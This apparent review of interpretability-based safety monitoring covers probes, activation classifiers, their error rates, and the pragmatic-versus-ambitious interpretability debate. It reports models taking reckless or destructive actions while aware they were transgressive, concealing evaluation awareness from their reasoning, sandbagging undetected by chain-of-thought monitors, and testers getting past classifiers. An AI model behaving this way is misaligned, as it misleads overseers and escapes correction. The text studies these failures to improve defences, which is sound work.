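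The last three rows are language models that classify each prompt by reading it. The overall error penalises false alarms on everyday prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues say in one place that their probes outperform language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but in the table the selected probe beats only the smallest model and comes close to the two larger ones, with wide uncertainties. As at Anthropic, a combination did best. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash for only the 8% or so of prompts where the probe's result was uncertain gave a lower error than using either alone.

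The results for disguised attacks are the most worrying. Even the best classifier in the table missed a fifth of them. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against an attacker who keeps adapting.

OpenAI added "activation classifiers" to the two larger GPT-5.6 models in July 2026. When a model's activations suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text going to the user while a separate check decides whether to block the answer. The whole monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, but those figures don't show how much the activation classifiers contributed. The UK AI Security Institute found ways past the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the weaknesses the institute reported, but the institute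 expected to find more.

Anthropic's and Google's published probes work on raw activations, without sparse autoencoders or named features. This fits the earlier comparisons, in which plain probes were often at least as accurate as methods using sparse autoencoders when labelled examples were available.

### What else interpretability does in system cards

Apart from these classifiers, developers use interpretability mainly to study how the model itself behaves. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. The model also didn't always write down that it was aware of being evaluated, so reading its written reasoning would miss some of that awareness.

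In 2025, Anthropic researchers found internal representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to suspicion of being tested. When they suppressed these representations, the model behaved worse in some cases.

A weapons capability test is informative only if the model tries. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors detecting it when researchers pushed it to evade them. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and OpenAI concluded that it needs auditing techniques beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on OpenAI's own High-level biology tests fell slightly, while Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. Differences between the tests could also explain the disagreement. Scores alone can't settle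 which explanation is right, but a reliable internal sign of holding back would help a good deal.

None of the three companies' system cards appears to describe using interpretability to list or remove a model's hazardous knowledge. Anthropic states that refusals and classifiers "don't change the knowledge stored in the underlying model". The companies could be doing more than they publish, since OpenAI withholds details of its safeguards that might help attackers. But a developer that had removed a model's knowledge of dangerous virology would presumably have less need to block virology questions.

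### Why monitoring needs less than removal

A model may represent a subject in many places, which makes removal harder but monitoring easier. Suppose hazardous knowledge leaves a readable trace in ten places, and a researcher has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Removal requires finding all ten, and the chance of that is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A monitor might need only one, and the chance of finding at least one is almost 100%. Real traces aren't independent and some are too weak to use, so the gap is smaller in practice. Redundancy may still be part of the reason Anthropic's probe did better when it read every layer.

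A monitor doesn't have to detect the knowledge itself. The earlier concern that a probe may respond only to the user's wording matters much less for a monitor than for an inventory of the model's knowledge, as long as the monitor flags the right conversations. A monitor's mistakes are also easier to correct than those made by editing the model. If a probe wrongly flags a question about yeast, a second classifier can overrule it a moment later, whereas an edit that damages the model's knowledge of yeast affects every user until someone repairs the weights.

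A developer that uses a monitor has to keep it running and retrain it for each new model, because patterns of activations differ between models. The developer also needs labelled examples of the misuse. The monitor gives no protection once the model's weights are public.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Results like these have helped move Google DeepMind's interpretability team away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues wrote that progress towards that goal had disappointed them, and that they thought researchers could too easily fool themselves when nothing outside the field tested their explanations. One example was sparse autoencoders, which had performed worse than plain probes in the team's own tests. The team now prefers to start from a concrete safety problem, try the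 simplest method first and measure progress on a task with a checkable result. It cited as an example Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, which used a fairly simple intervention to answer a question that mattered before a release.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the ambitious programme was still viable, because researchers were finding simpler circuits that explained models' behaviour more faithfully. He also argued that properly understanding a model is most valuable when its behaviour fits more than one explanation, for instance when it may be scheming. He compared this to using a debugger on a program instead of printing out a few values and guessing.

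The pragmatic side has the better evidence on monitoring known kinds of weapons misuse, since simple probes already work in commercial systems and were built without a complete understanding of the models. Probes are much less help in finding dangerous knowledge that nobody has listed, as Amodei hoped to do, because a probe trained on known hazards may miss a new one. A complete understanding could in principle reveal such knowledge, but no one has come close to achieving one for a frontier model.
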